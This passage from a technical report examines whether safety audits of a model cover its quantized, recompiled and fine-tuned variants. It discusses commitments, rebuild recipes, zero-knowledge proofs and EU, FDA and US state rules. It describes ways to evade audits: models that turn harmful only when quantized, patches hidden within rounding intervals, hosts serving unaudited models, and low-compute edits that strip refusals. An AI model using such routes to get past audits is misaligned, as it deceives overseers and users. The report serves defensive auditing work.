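An audit's capability findings plausibly hold for quantized and recompiled variants, provided that refusals did not lower the measured scores. These findings appear to carry over better than findings about refusals partly because of where auditors set the limit. If a model scores 20 per cent and the limit for concern is 50, a variant can change a good deal without crossing it. A refusal rate of 95 per cent with a margin of 2 points leaves no such room, and neither would a capability score of 49 per cent.

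### Applying this to the running case

Arguments based on typical rounding errors hold only if nobody designed the variant to behave differently. Kaya, summarizing earlier work, reports that a developer can make a model that behaves well at full precision, the form auditors test, but behaves badly once quantized. A true worst-case bound would still hold, but an extrapolation from other people's builds would not. An auditor who has no reason to trust the developer should test the file that users will get.

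Kaya advises comparing each 4-bit build with its original even when nobody is suspected of cheating, because nothing in the study predicted which builds would shift. In the running example, the host should therefore retest the 4-bit build before release. After the move to a new chip, replaying the 4-bit build's earlier replies may be enough if the replay shows only rounding differences. Once the adapter is added, the host should run a new comparison of the whole system with the audited bf16 model, which also picks up anything the earlier steps missed.

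The table lists the kinds of finding the auditor might have reported about the bf16 model. We assume that the changes happen in this order.

| Finding | Sameness it needs | 4-bit build | New chip | House-style adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training data included a certain source | Common descent | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The training data did not include a certain source | Common descent, plus a record of data added later | Holds for plain rounding; otherwise check the sample text | Holds | Check the customer's data |
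| Exact replies to the audited prompts | Identical output bits | Retest | Retest, unless the new kernels reproduce the old bits | Retest |
| One-token answers to multiple-choice questions | Top-1 equivalence | Retest the unsure answers and a sample of the rest | Retest the near ties | Retest all |
| Refusal rate | Equal rates of named behaviours | Retest, including jailbreak prompts | Replay; retest if it shows more than rounding | Retest |
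| A rare, severe failure stays below 0.1% | An upper limit on the variant's own rate | Retest with at least 3,000 replies | Replay; retest if it shows more than rounding | Retest with at least 3,000 replies |
| Upper limit on a dangerous capability | An upper limit on the variant's own score | Short retest, with refusals out of the way | Replay; retest if it shows more than rounding | Retest |
| A proof, if one existed | Same real-valued function, plus known arithmetic | New proof, perhaps faster with the old one | Redo the rounding bounds | New proof, unless the weights stay in a certified region |

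## How can a commitment to audited weights cover later variants?

A commitment to a checkpoint covers only that exact file, since changing even one bit gives an unrelated hash. If the auditor in the running example publishes only the hash of the bf16 checkpoint, a customer can't use it to tell an honest 4-bit build from a tampered one.

The auditor or developer therefore has to make a new commitment or connect the new file to the old one. There are four main ways to do this.

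| Remedy | What it proves | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and commit to the file that users will run | The file is the one the auditor tested | A full audit of each build | Any later build |
| Commit to the source and an exact recipe, then rebuild | The file is what the recipe makes from the source | Access to the source weights and a complete recipe | How the build behaves |
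| Commit to a list of tested versions | The file is on the list | Tests for each entry | Anything not on the list |
| Prove that the change lies in an allowed class | A limit on the size or structure of the change | Minutes to hours of computation | How the changed model behaves |

### Committing to the file that will run

The simplest remedy is to quantize the model before auditing it. In the running example, the auditor would test the 4-bit build and publish its hash. The build's relation to the bf16 checkpoint would then hardly matter, because no finding about the checkpoint's behaviour would have to hold for the build.

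A signature from whoever made the build is a weaker guarantee, because a dishonest publisher can sign a tampered build. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that such a signature shows who published a quantized file, but not that the file came from the source it names.

The commitment should cover everything that affects the replies, including the prompt template and any adapter. It also helps to hash the weights in a fixed order, as *NanoZK* (2026) does, so that harmless reordering doesn't change the hash. *VRMaaS* (2026) gives every weight an identifier that depends partly on which quantized form it belongs to, so nobody can pass off a value from one form as a value from another.

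*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a zero-knowledge audit for developers who keep their weights secret and may not want to hand over every new build. The auditor chooses a measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then reveals the test text. The developer proves what the committed model scores on that text. A developer who saw the text before committing could tune the model to it.

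For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, committing to the weights took 138 to 206 seconds and is needed once per checkpoint. Proving a score on 512 tokens took another 41 to 59 seconds. At that rate, 500 texts of this length would take about seven hours. These times are sums of separately measured operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete system could be slower. The safety measures that Liang and colleagues describe also score prepared text or logits, whereas an ordinary refusal test examines replies that the model writes.

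### Rebuilding the file from a recipe

A developer can instead commit to the audited checkpoint and to an exact recipe for quantizing it. Anyone who has both can rebuild the 4-bit file and compare hashes. Software distributors already work this way. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, came out identical when rebuilt.

The recipe must include details that a label such as "INT8" leaves out. Chen had to work out three of them to rebuild an existing INT8 checkpoint of Qwen3-1.7B from its bf16 parent:

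- The tool computes each scale by dividing the largest weight by 127.5, not 127.
- It stores the scales in bf16.
- It also uses bf16 when it divides the weights by their scales.

When all three details were right, the rebuilt file had the same hash as the original. In an earlier attempt, Chen did the last division in FP32, and 6.42 per cent of the integer weights differed.

For example, suppose a weight divided by its scale is 100.7. In FP32, the result rounds to 101. But bf16 numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so in bf16 100.7 first becomes 100.5. Ties usually round to the even integer, so the final result is 100.

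Publishers of popular builds don't record enough of these details. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained model weights. None of the 198 recorded the full build environment (the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings), partly because the GGUF format has no field for it, so none met Liu and Tsai's standard for a rebuild. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them.

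A skilled person can sometimes supply the missing information. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories and could not reproduce any of the Q4_K_M files from the published information alone. After they added a compiler setting and, for some models, a list of the precision used for each table of weights, seven of eight files matched exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on ARM.

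The compiler setting controls whether the processor combines a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a calculator keeps two significant digits and computes 1.3 × 1.7 − 2.2. If it rounds the product from 2.21 to 2.2 before subtracting, the answer is 0, but if it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.01. The quantizer searches for the scale that gives each block of weights the smallest error, so a tiny difference can make it choose another scale and store different bytes. With one choice of setting, which isn't the default in llama.cpp, every platform that Liu and Tsai tested produced the same file, and perplexity rose by only 0.06 per cent.

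The calibration data needs its own hash. Many GGUF builds use a file of measurements that show which weights matter most on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed this file, their version did not match the publisher's, so the publisher has to supply the original.

Requiring an exact match is harder than accepting a near one, but much safer, because a near match leaves room for tampering. Legitimate differences between platforms were large enough to hide random changes to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, or six million weights in a model with three billion. A targeted edit to the model's embedding, the table that turns tokens into activations, also escaped detection. Changing just one weight can ruin some models.

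Checking random blocks of the file saves work only if the tampering is widespread. If a share $p$ of the blocks is wrong, about $3/p$ random checks will find at least one bad block 95 per cent of the time, which means 300 checks if 1 per cent of the blocks are wrong. If only one block in a file of a million is wrong, the checker has to examine 950,000 blocks to have the same chance of finding it.

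A successful rebuild shows where a file came from, but not how it behaves. A model designed to turn harmful when quantized would pass this check, because the quantization followed the declared recipe. The host in the running example would therefore still have to test the 4-bit build. But that test would cover every copy anyone makes with the same recipe, and a customer could check that nobody had altered the file since the test.

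The recipe for a fine-tune is much longer because it includes the training data, their order, the random seeds and the kernels. *VeriLoRA* (2025) avoids publishing all this by proving in zero knowledge that the steps of a low-rank fine-tune were computed correctly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) relies on trusted hardware and has the client check a random sample of the training steps. Both methods provide evidence of how a patch was made, but the patched model still needs to be tested.

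A rebuild can also fail to detect some patches. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a way to patch a 4-bit model while keeping every weight within the interval that rounds to its stored value. In the four-weight example, a server could use 0.44 instead of 0.40, and quantizing its weights again with the same scales would return the original file exactly, so comparing hashes would not reveal the patch. The method stores the patch in a separate file, which an honest operator can also commit to.

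### Committing to a list of tested versions

An auditor who has tested several builds can cover them all with one hash by using a Merkle tree. Suppose the auditor has approved four builds, A, B, C and D. The auditor hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs until only one is left:

$$h_{AB} = H(h_A, h_B), \qquad h_{CD} = H(h_C, h_D), \qquad R = H(h_{AB}, h_{CD})$$

The auditor publishes $R$, called the root. To prove that build C is on the list, the host supplies the file and two hashes, $h_D$ and $h_{AB}$. The customer hashes the file to get $h_C$, combines it with $h_D$ to get $h_{CD}$, combines $h_{AB}$ with $h_{CD}$, and checks that the result is $R$. If someone has altered the file, the customer gets a different $h_C$, and no one knows a practical way to find two other hashes that would still produce $R$.

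With four builds, the auditor could just as easily publish all four hashes. The tree is more useful for long lists, because doubling the list adds only one hash to each proof. In a list of 1,024 builds, each proof contains ten hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. Scaramuzza and colleagues use a Merkle tree this way for a list of approved inputs, and the same construction works for models.

Testing takes the most work because each entry should describe a whole set-up, and four builds, three serving programs and five adapters already make 60 combinations. The auditor could reduce this work by using replay, as described earlier, to check changes of serving program. Each entry could also include the test results and margins, so that customers know what "approved" meant.

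The auditor also has to publish a new root whenever a build is added to the list, because the addition changes the root. If the auditor later finds a fault in build C and removes it from the list, build C will still verify against the old root. Customers therefore need dated roots and a way to find out which is the latest.

A list suits the running example because there are few versions. The auditor could add the 4-bit build after testing it, and later add that build combined with the house-style adapter. If customers produced a new adapter every day, testing each one would soon become impractical.

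### Proving that a patch stays within limits

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes proofs for developers who patch often and want to keep their weights secret. The original developer commits to the weights $W_0$. Whoever patches the model commits to the new weights $W^*$ and proves that the difference, $\Delta = W^* - W_0$, belongs to a class that the auditor allows. The class can limit the rank of the change, its length or the number of weights changed.

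The rank proof treats a matrix as a polynomial in two variables, with one term for each entry. Suppose the patch changes four weights by 1 and 2 in the first row, and by 3 and 6 in the second. This is a rank-1 change, so its polynomial factors:

$$1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY = (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y)$$

The patcher commits to the factors, and the auditor then picks a random point, such as $X = 2$ and $Y = 5$. Both sides equal 77. If the last weight had changed by 7 instead of 6, the left side would be 87. A change of higher rank can't factor this way, and a false factorization is very unlikely to match at a random point. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the probability is below $2^{-243}$. As published, the protocol reveals the polynomials' values at the chosen point, which leaks a little information about the weights unless the patcher masks them.

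The sparsity proof works similarly. The patcher commits to a list of changes and proves that at most $k$ of them are non-zero. The auditor multiplies each weight's change by a random number and adds up the results. Suppose the patcher lists changes of 0, 5, 0 and 0, but the real changes are 0, 5, 0 and 2. With the random numbers 3, 1, 4 and 6, the listed changes add up to 5 and the real ones to 17.

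### An error in the length proof

The length proof adds up all the changes after giving each a random plus or minus sign. For changes of 3 and 4, whose length is 5, the possible sums are 7, 1, −1 and −7. The root mean square of these sums is also 5, so large sums suggest a long change. The protocol computes $m$ such sums and accepts the patch if none exceeds

$$\tau = \varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(2m/\delta)}$$

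in size, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted length and $\delta$ is the intended chance of error. With 40 sums and $\delta = 0.005$, the threshold is 4.4ε.

Shang and colleagues claim that a patch longer than about 1.35ε would then pass at most 0.5 per cent of the time, but their proof doesn't establish this. Catching cheating requires showing that a long change rarely gives only small sums. The appendix instead uses the formula from a standard result that a short change rarely gives a large sum.

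For a patch of length 1.5ε, the appendix's mistaken formula gives a probability of at most 2.7 per cent that a single sum stays below the threshold. If the patch is spread over many weights, the sums are close to normally distributed, and the true probability is about 99.7 per cent. All 40 sums then stay below the threshold about 87 per cent of the time, so the protocol should catch only about 13 per cent of such patches. The paper reports that the protocol caught 498 of 500, which doesn't fit the published threshold.

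A weaker guarantee does hold. Any patch longer than about 7.1ε fails at least 99.5 per cent of the time, by the Paley–Zygmund inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far below its average. This may still not be enough for an auditor who wants certainty, because the random signs come from a hash of the commitments. A cheat who fails can make a fresh commitment to the same weights and get new signs. With a 0.5 per cent chance of success, this would take about 200 attempts on average. Using more sums would make cheating harder.

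### What do these proofs cost?

Shang and colleagues measured the costs for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

| Limit on the patch | Proof size | Time to check | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, with 40 random sums | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s |
| Rank of at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s |
| At most 100 changed weights | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s |

Groth16, a general-purpose proof system, can prove the length limit directly with a 192-byte proof, but producing that proof would take about 11 hours.

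They also certified a low-rank fine-tune of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which took 6.2 minutes on one processor core and produced a 1.7 MB proof. A model with 7 billion parameters has enough weights to fill about 417 matrices of the size in the table, so rank proofs for all of them would take roughly 3.3 hours on one core. The prototype is written in Python and simulates part of the cryptography, so these times are only a rough guide to how long a secure version would take.

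### Rounding doesn't fit the allowed classes

A proof that the weight changes are low-rank or sparse can't cover an ordinary 4-bit build. Rounding changes nearly every weight, so a sparsity limit would have to allow about 16.8 million changes in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The rounding errors also follow no simple pattern across rows and columns, so their rank is almost certainly 4,096. Writing the errors as a product of two matrices would then take twice as many numbers as listing them.

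A limit on how far the weights can move would have to be very loose to allow rounding. By the earlier rough estimate, 4-bit rounding moves weights about ten times as far as five steps of harmful fine-tuning did, so a limit that allows the 4-bit build would also allow the harmful patch.

Even an adapter can fail a rank proof because of rounding. The product $BA$ has a low rank, but if the developer adds it to the weights and saves the result in bf16, each weight is rounded separately. The difference between the original and saved weights then almost certainly has full rank. Keeping the adapter in a separate file avoids this.

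Rebuilding suits quantization better. The source and the recipe determine every rounding error, even though the errors look patternless. Shang and colleagues leave changes in precision to future work.

They also claim that if a patch may change a fixed share of the weights in any way, a proof must be about as long as the list of weights. This applies only to proofs that remain secure against unlimited computing power, in a setting without commitments. It doesn't rule out short proofs of the usual kind, such as the 192-byte one above.

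The argument for the claim also seems incomplete. It treats the task as deciding whether two lists differ in at most $t$ places or in at least $3t$. When $t$ is a fixed share of the list, comparing a small random sample of places is enough to tell these cases apart. If $t$ is 10 per cent, about 10 per cent or less of the sampled places would differ in the first case, and about 30 per cent or more in the second.

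Shang and colleagues stress that meeting a structural limit does not guarantee "correctness or benign behavior", whatever the class of change. The rank-1 adapter described earlier caused broad misalignment, yet it would pass a rank-8 limit. An auditor could use a proof that the limit was met to confirm that a customer made only the kind of patch the contract allows, but would still have to test the patched model.

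### The fixed-point gap

Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a committed model produced a particular reply. However, the model in the proof is usually another quantized variant.

Most proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, where addition and multiplication take little computation but floating-point rounding takes a lot. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) estimate in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that proving one block of a model would take 33.87 hours in floating point and 95.46 seconds in integers. Developers therefore convert the model to fixed point, in which each number is an integer times a fixed scale. They also replace functions such as square roots with lookup tables. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) represents all parameters as integers, and Liang and colleagues use an integer copy of the weights for their audits.

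If $\mathcal{M}$ is the original model and $\mathcal{M}_Q$ is the fixed-point one, the proof shows that $\mathcal{M}_Q$ gave the reply. To measure how much the two differ, Yoon and colleagues define the fidelity error

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[d(\mathcal{M}(x), \mathcal{M}_Q(x))\big]$$

which is the average difference between the two models' outputs over some set of prompts. The difference $d$ can be a distance between logits, a KL divergence or a gap in accuracy. As with any quantized build, a small average doesn't guarantee that refusals stay the same.

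The loss of accuracy can be small. *ZKTorch* (2025) used 10 bits for most models and 12 for one, and its benchmark scores stayed level with the usual baselines. Yoon and colleagues tested nine language models and found that rounding the activations did much more harm than rounding the weights. In several large models, most of the damage came from the lookup table for the inverse square root used to rescale the activations. Making that table more precise restored performance almost to its original level.

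Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error of current tools at up to 0.1 per cent. They leave the audit's designer to check that this is small enough for the regulation in question, or to prove a separate limit on the error.

The conversion also brings back the problem of changing commitments. A proof system first compiles the model into a circuit, a fixed list of the operations to be proved. In the framework of Scaramuzza and colleagues, the commitment covers the circuit, the calibration data, the calibrated weights and the lookup tables. If the developer recompiles the circuit or recalibrates the scales, the commitment changes and no earlier proof counts for the new version, even if the original checkpoint is unchanged.

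The cleanest solution is to audit and serve the same fixed-point model. *Sable* (2026) aims to prove exactly what the server computed, which is difficult when floating-point inference gives variable results. With fixed-point arithmetic, the audited model, the served model and the model in the proof can all be the same. An audit of the bf16 checkpoint would then cover only the model from which the served version was derived.

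### Does the server run the committed version?

All four remedies apply only to files, so a dishonest host could still publish a valid commitment while running something else. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. They suggest closing it with trusted hardware that reports which program it has loaded, signed public logs of every model the server loads, or a chain of hashes that links each request and reply to the commitment.

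A full zero-knowledge proof of each reply would also work, but it is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. The server commits to all its activations in a Merkle tree. The client picks a random output and follows a random path back to the input. At each step, it checks one activation against the committed weights and the activations that feed into it.

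This catches a server that has substituted a very different model. The formal guarantee does not cover models that behave alike, so it might miss a host that replaced the approved 4-bit build with one slightly cheaper to run. Replay with a known seed suits that case better.

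## When do laws treat a changed model as a new one?

Most laws treat a changed model or product as new only if the change could affect its safety, purpose or compliance with the rules. This is more lenient than comparing hashes, which treats every altered file as new. Laws also have to specify whether the original developer or whoever made the change is responsible for the result.

Several of the rules depend on how much computation went into training. Suppose the model in the running example has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives

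$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

In the EU, a language model trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations normally counts as a general-purpose AI model. Stricter duties for models "with systemic risk" start at $10^{25}$, and California's law on frontier models starts at $10^{26}$. Some of the rules below would therefore apply only to a larger version of the example model.

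### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI, including recruitment, as high-risk. The provider of such a system must first put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuned models.

After that, the test is whether someone makes a "substantial modification". *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(23). The change must be one "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", and it must either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the result is legally a new system and needs a new assessment.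 If a third party makes the change, that party becomes the provider, with all the duties that follow.

The definition mentions neither quantization nor recompiling. The closest example to recompiling is "change of operating system or software architecture" in Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital is broader than the article, since it covers changes that "may affect" compliance, not only those that do.

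Suppose a company uses the example model to rank job applicants. The model's provider must declare a level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The 4-bit build is probably a substantial modification if it falls below that level and the original assessment didn't plan for it, but it isn't one if it still meets every requirement. The same test applies to the new kernels and the house-style adapter, so someone has to measure the effect of each change before answering the legal question.

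The Act sets no numerical threshold for the size of the effect. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which a model recommends urgent care in 29.0 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent afterwards. The paper treats whether this change requires a new assessment as a legal question. The Commission may settle some of these cases in guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation in June 2026, according to Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

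Schnurr's own examples show how little a change has to resemble engineering. An HR department that lowers the cut-off for its shortlist can alter the system's risks without touching the code or the training data. In another example, a vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model for a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether that is substantial depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated it. (Schnurr's paper belongs to a series with support from companies including Apple and Microsoft.)

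### Changes approved in advance

A provider can avoid some reassessments by describing future changes in the original assessment. For high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act doesn't treat changes to the system or its performance as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

Assessing a change in advance is easier for quantization than for fine-tuning. A provider can build the 4-bit file before the assessment and have both versions assessed. But nobody can assess an adapter that a customer hasn't trained yet. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that reliably limits how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

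The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* explains that planned modifications, such as retraining, need no new marketing submission if they follow the plan's protocol and meet its acceptance criteria. The developer must specify in advance the test that a retrained model has to pass, but doesn't have to predict what retraining will do. The statute behind these plans covers changes to devices in general and doesn't mention quantization or recompiling.

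If the example model were part of a medical device that advises patients on their symptoms, a plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | 4-bit builds from one exact recipe; kernels for a list of chips; style adapters up to rank 16 |
| Test | The authorized version and the new one answer the same 1,550 descriptions of urgent symptoms |
| Acceptance criterion | The test rules out a fall of 2 points or more in the rate of urgent-care advice |
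| If the new version fails | It stays out of use, or the developer makes a new submission |

The number of prompts comes from the earlier formula for a one-sided test, assuming 10 per cent churn and an 80 per cent chance of passing a version with no true shift. The fine-tune that lowered urgent-care advice by 18 points would almost certainly fail. Every version is compared with the authorized one, so a series of small permitted changes can't add up to a large change.

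A change that passes its own test can still cause problems in other systems that use the model's output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. An update under an approved plan makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But its scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may miss patients whose condition is getting worse, although nobody has changed it. The same could happen to a safety filter tuned to the bf16 model's replies.

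The provider also has an incentive to make the plan broad, because the plan's breadth decides who pays for reassessment later. A plan that permitted "any adapter" with only a weak test would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

### The one-third criterion for general-purpose models

A general-purpose chat model has no single intended purpose, so the definition of substantial modification doesn't fit it well. The Act's preamble says people can fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act never clearly defines an AI model.

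Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), whether a changed model counts as new depends on who changes it. For the original provider, the guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the main training run and including everything that the provider, or someone acting for the provider, does to the model afterwards. The guidelines name quantization as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends.

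The developer's 4-bit build is therefore the same model in law, so the developer's duties continue. The developer must keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, the risk assessment too. Being the same model in law doesn't mean that audit findings carry over to the build.

Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The guidelines' indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, a third is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about as much as training it on another 5 trillion tokens. An adapter trained on a million tokens would use about one five-millionth of that.

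If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other model. For the example model, this fixed threshold is about a seventh of the threshold based on its actual compute, so a modifier who can't estimate the compute faces a stricter rule.

The part of the guidelines on other modifiers mentions neither quantization nor recompiling. A third party who makes a 4-bit copy does little or no training, so the criterion would almost never make them a provider. The same is true of a host that changes kernels.

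The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also in some tension with the European Commission's own *General FAQ*. The guidelines treat compute as an indication of a significant change, so a patch that used little compute might still qualify because of its effects. The FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third mark. A small modifier who relied on the FAQ would probably be safe in practice, because the Commission bases its enforcement on the same interpretation.

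### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for models with systemic risk. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a provider that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lets a provider skip some work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

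The safe reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must know enough about it, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
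- Its scores on light benchmarks, for general and risk-specific capabilities, are no higher than the reference's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that it has risen.

A model that meets these conditions doesn't need evaluation by independent outside experts for that risk. The provider also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can skip the six-monthly updates of its report to the EU's AI Office. It doesn't have to publish a summary of that report either, an exemption that CSET criticises because it limits public scrutiny. The provider must still do its own evaluations.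 If the reference model later loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another safe reference model or do the skipped work.

The benchmark condition is a poor check on a quantized build because it covers only increases in capability, and a 4-bit build usually scores slightly lower than the original. A build that had become more willing to help with weapons could easily meet it. The third condition covers such a change only if the provider knows of it or has other grounds for concern. A comparison of refusal rates would therefore be a sensible part of any claim that a quantized model is "similarly safe".

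Under the chapter, one model can have many versions, though quantization and recompiling aren't mentioned. Its risk assessment covers versions that are "used widely", which could include a popular 4-bit build. If a deliberate change materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable, the provider must finish a new full assessment before releasing the changed version.

### California and New York

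California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks.

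The law doesn't define "substantially modified" or mention quantization or recompiling. Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Developers could choose different criteria, such as a compute threshold or a shift in refusals. The criterion is public, but a developer can choose one that its own 4-bit versions will never meet.

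A customer who adds a small adapter to someone else's frontier model isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, because the customer has used far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. The change could therefore go unreported even if it greatly affected the model's behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also has a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The state amended the act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, so the results for the running example are probably much the same.

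### The running example under each rule

The table assumes that the developer makes the 4-bit build, the host changes the kernels and the customer trains the adapter.

| Rule | 4-bit build | New kernels | House-style adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk system | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Same test, though a correct kernel should rarely meet it | Same test; if the change is substantial, the customer becomes the provider |
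| EU, general-purpose model | Same model; the developer updates the documentation | The host doesn't become a provider | Far below the one-third criterion |
| EU Code of Practice (a larger model, if the developer has signed) | New full assessment if the build materially undermines the safety case | Same test, very unlikely to be met | The code doesn't bind the customer |
| California (a much larger model) | New report if substantial under the developer's own criteria | Almost certainly no new report | No duty for the customer |
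| FDA, with a suitable plan | No new submission if it passes the plan's test | No new submission if it passes | No new submission if it passes |

### Should the test be compute or behaviour?

The one-third criterion misses the harmful changes that take the least compute. The five steps of fine-tuning made Llama-2-7b-Chat give extremely harmful replies to half of the test requests, yet they would use millions of times less compute than the threshold. Direct edits such as abliteration need no training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists the amount of fine-tuning as easy to measure but not a good proxy for risk on its own.

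Pacchiardi and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's research service, propose measuring a model's behaviour directly. They exclude changes to file formats, chips and algorithms that leave the results identical, and count both quantization and fine-tuning as changes that can affect behaviour. New kernels rarely give bit-identical results, so even a recompiled model would need some allowance for small numerical differences. The researchers leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

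Their preferred measure compares the two versions' levels in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

$$d = \sum_i |C_i - C'_i|$$

If the original has levels of 3, 4, 2 and 5, and the variant has 3, 3.8, 2 and 4.9, the distance is 0.3. But a patch that removed refusals and left every ability intact would produce a distance of zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities don't, and leave measures of tendencies to future work. A behavioural criterion detects a patch only if it measures the behaviour that the patch changed.

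Their alternative compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions, using a score called CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement between the two versions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance from models of the same accuracy. Suppose both versions answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer 90 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 / 3$, or about 65 per cent, so the score is 0.71. The score is below 1 because the versions answer some questions differently, even though their accuracy is the same.

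The version of CAPA that uses probabilities can give a model a score of zero against an exact copy of itself, the same as for two unrelated models. It computes observed agreement by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products. If a model always gives the right option 70 per cent and the other three 10 per cent each, its observed agreement with its copy is $0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.52$. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so the score is zero. A regulator who set a fixed threshold could therefore declare an unchanged model new. The regulator could avoid this by comparing the variant's score against the original with the original's score against itself.

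Compute still has advantages over behavioural tests. A modifier can calculate it before starting, but can run a behavioural test only on the finished model. Anyone with the modifier's training records can check the figure. The Commission also wants to avoid burdening the many businesses that make small changes to existing models, and fully evaluating a house-style adapter would usually cost far more than making it.

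The best defence of the one-third criterion is that the original provider may already be responsible for patches that take little compute. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't foresee how such large modifications will affect a model's systemic risk. Smaller ones are easier to anticipate, and the Code of Practice requires safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning. This division of labour is reasonable for the largest models, but the developer of the example model has no such duty because the model is below $10^{25}$ operations.

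Lowering the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider wouldn't help much to catch models that have stopped refusing harmful requests. The provider of a modified ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to document the change, describe the added training data and have a copyright policy. None of these duties requires testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Comparing the original and modified models' responses to the same few hundred prompts would address that risk more directly, and regulators could require this without making every modifier a provider.
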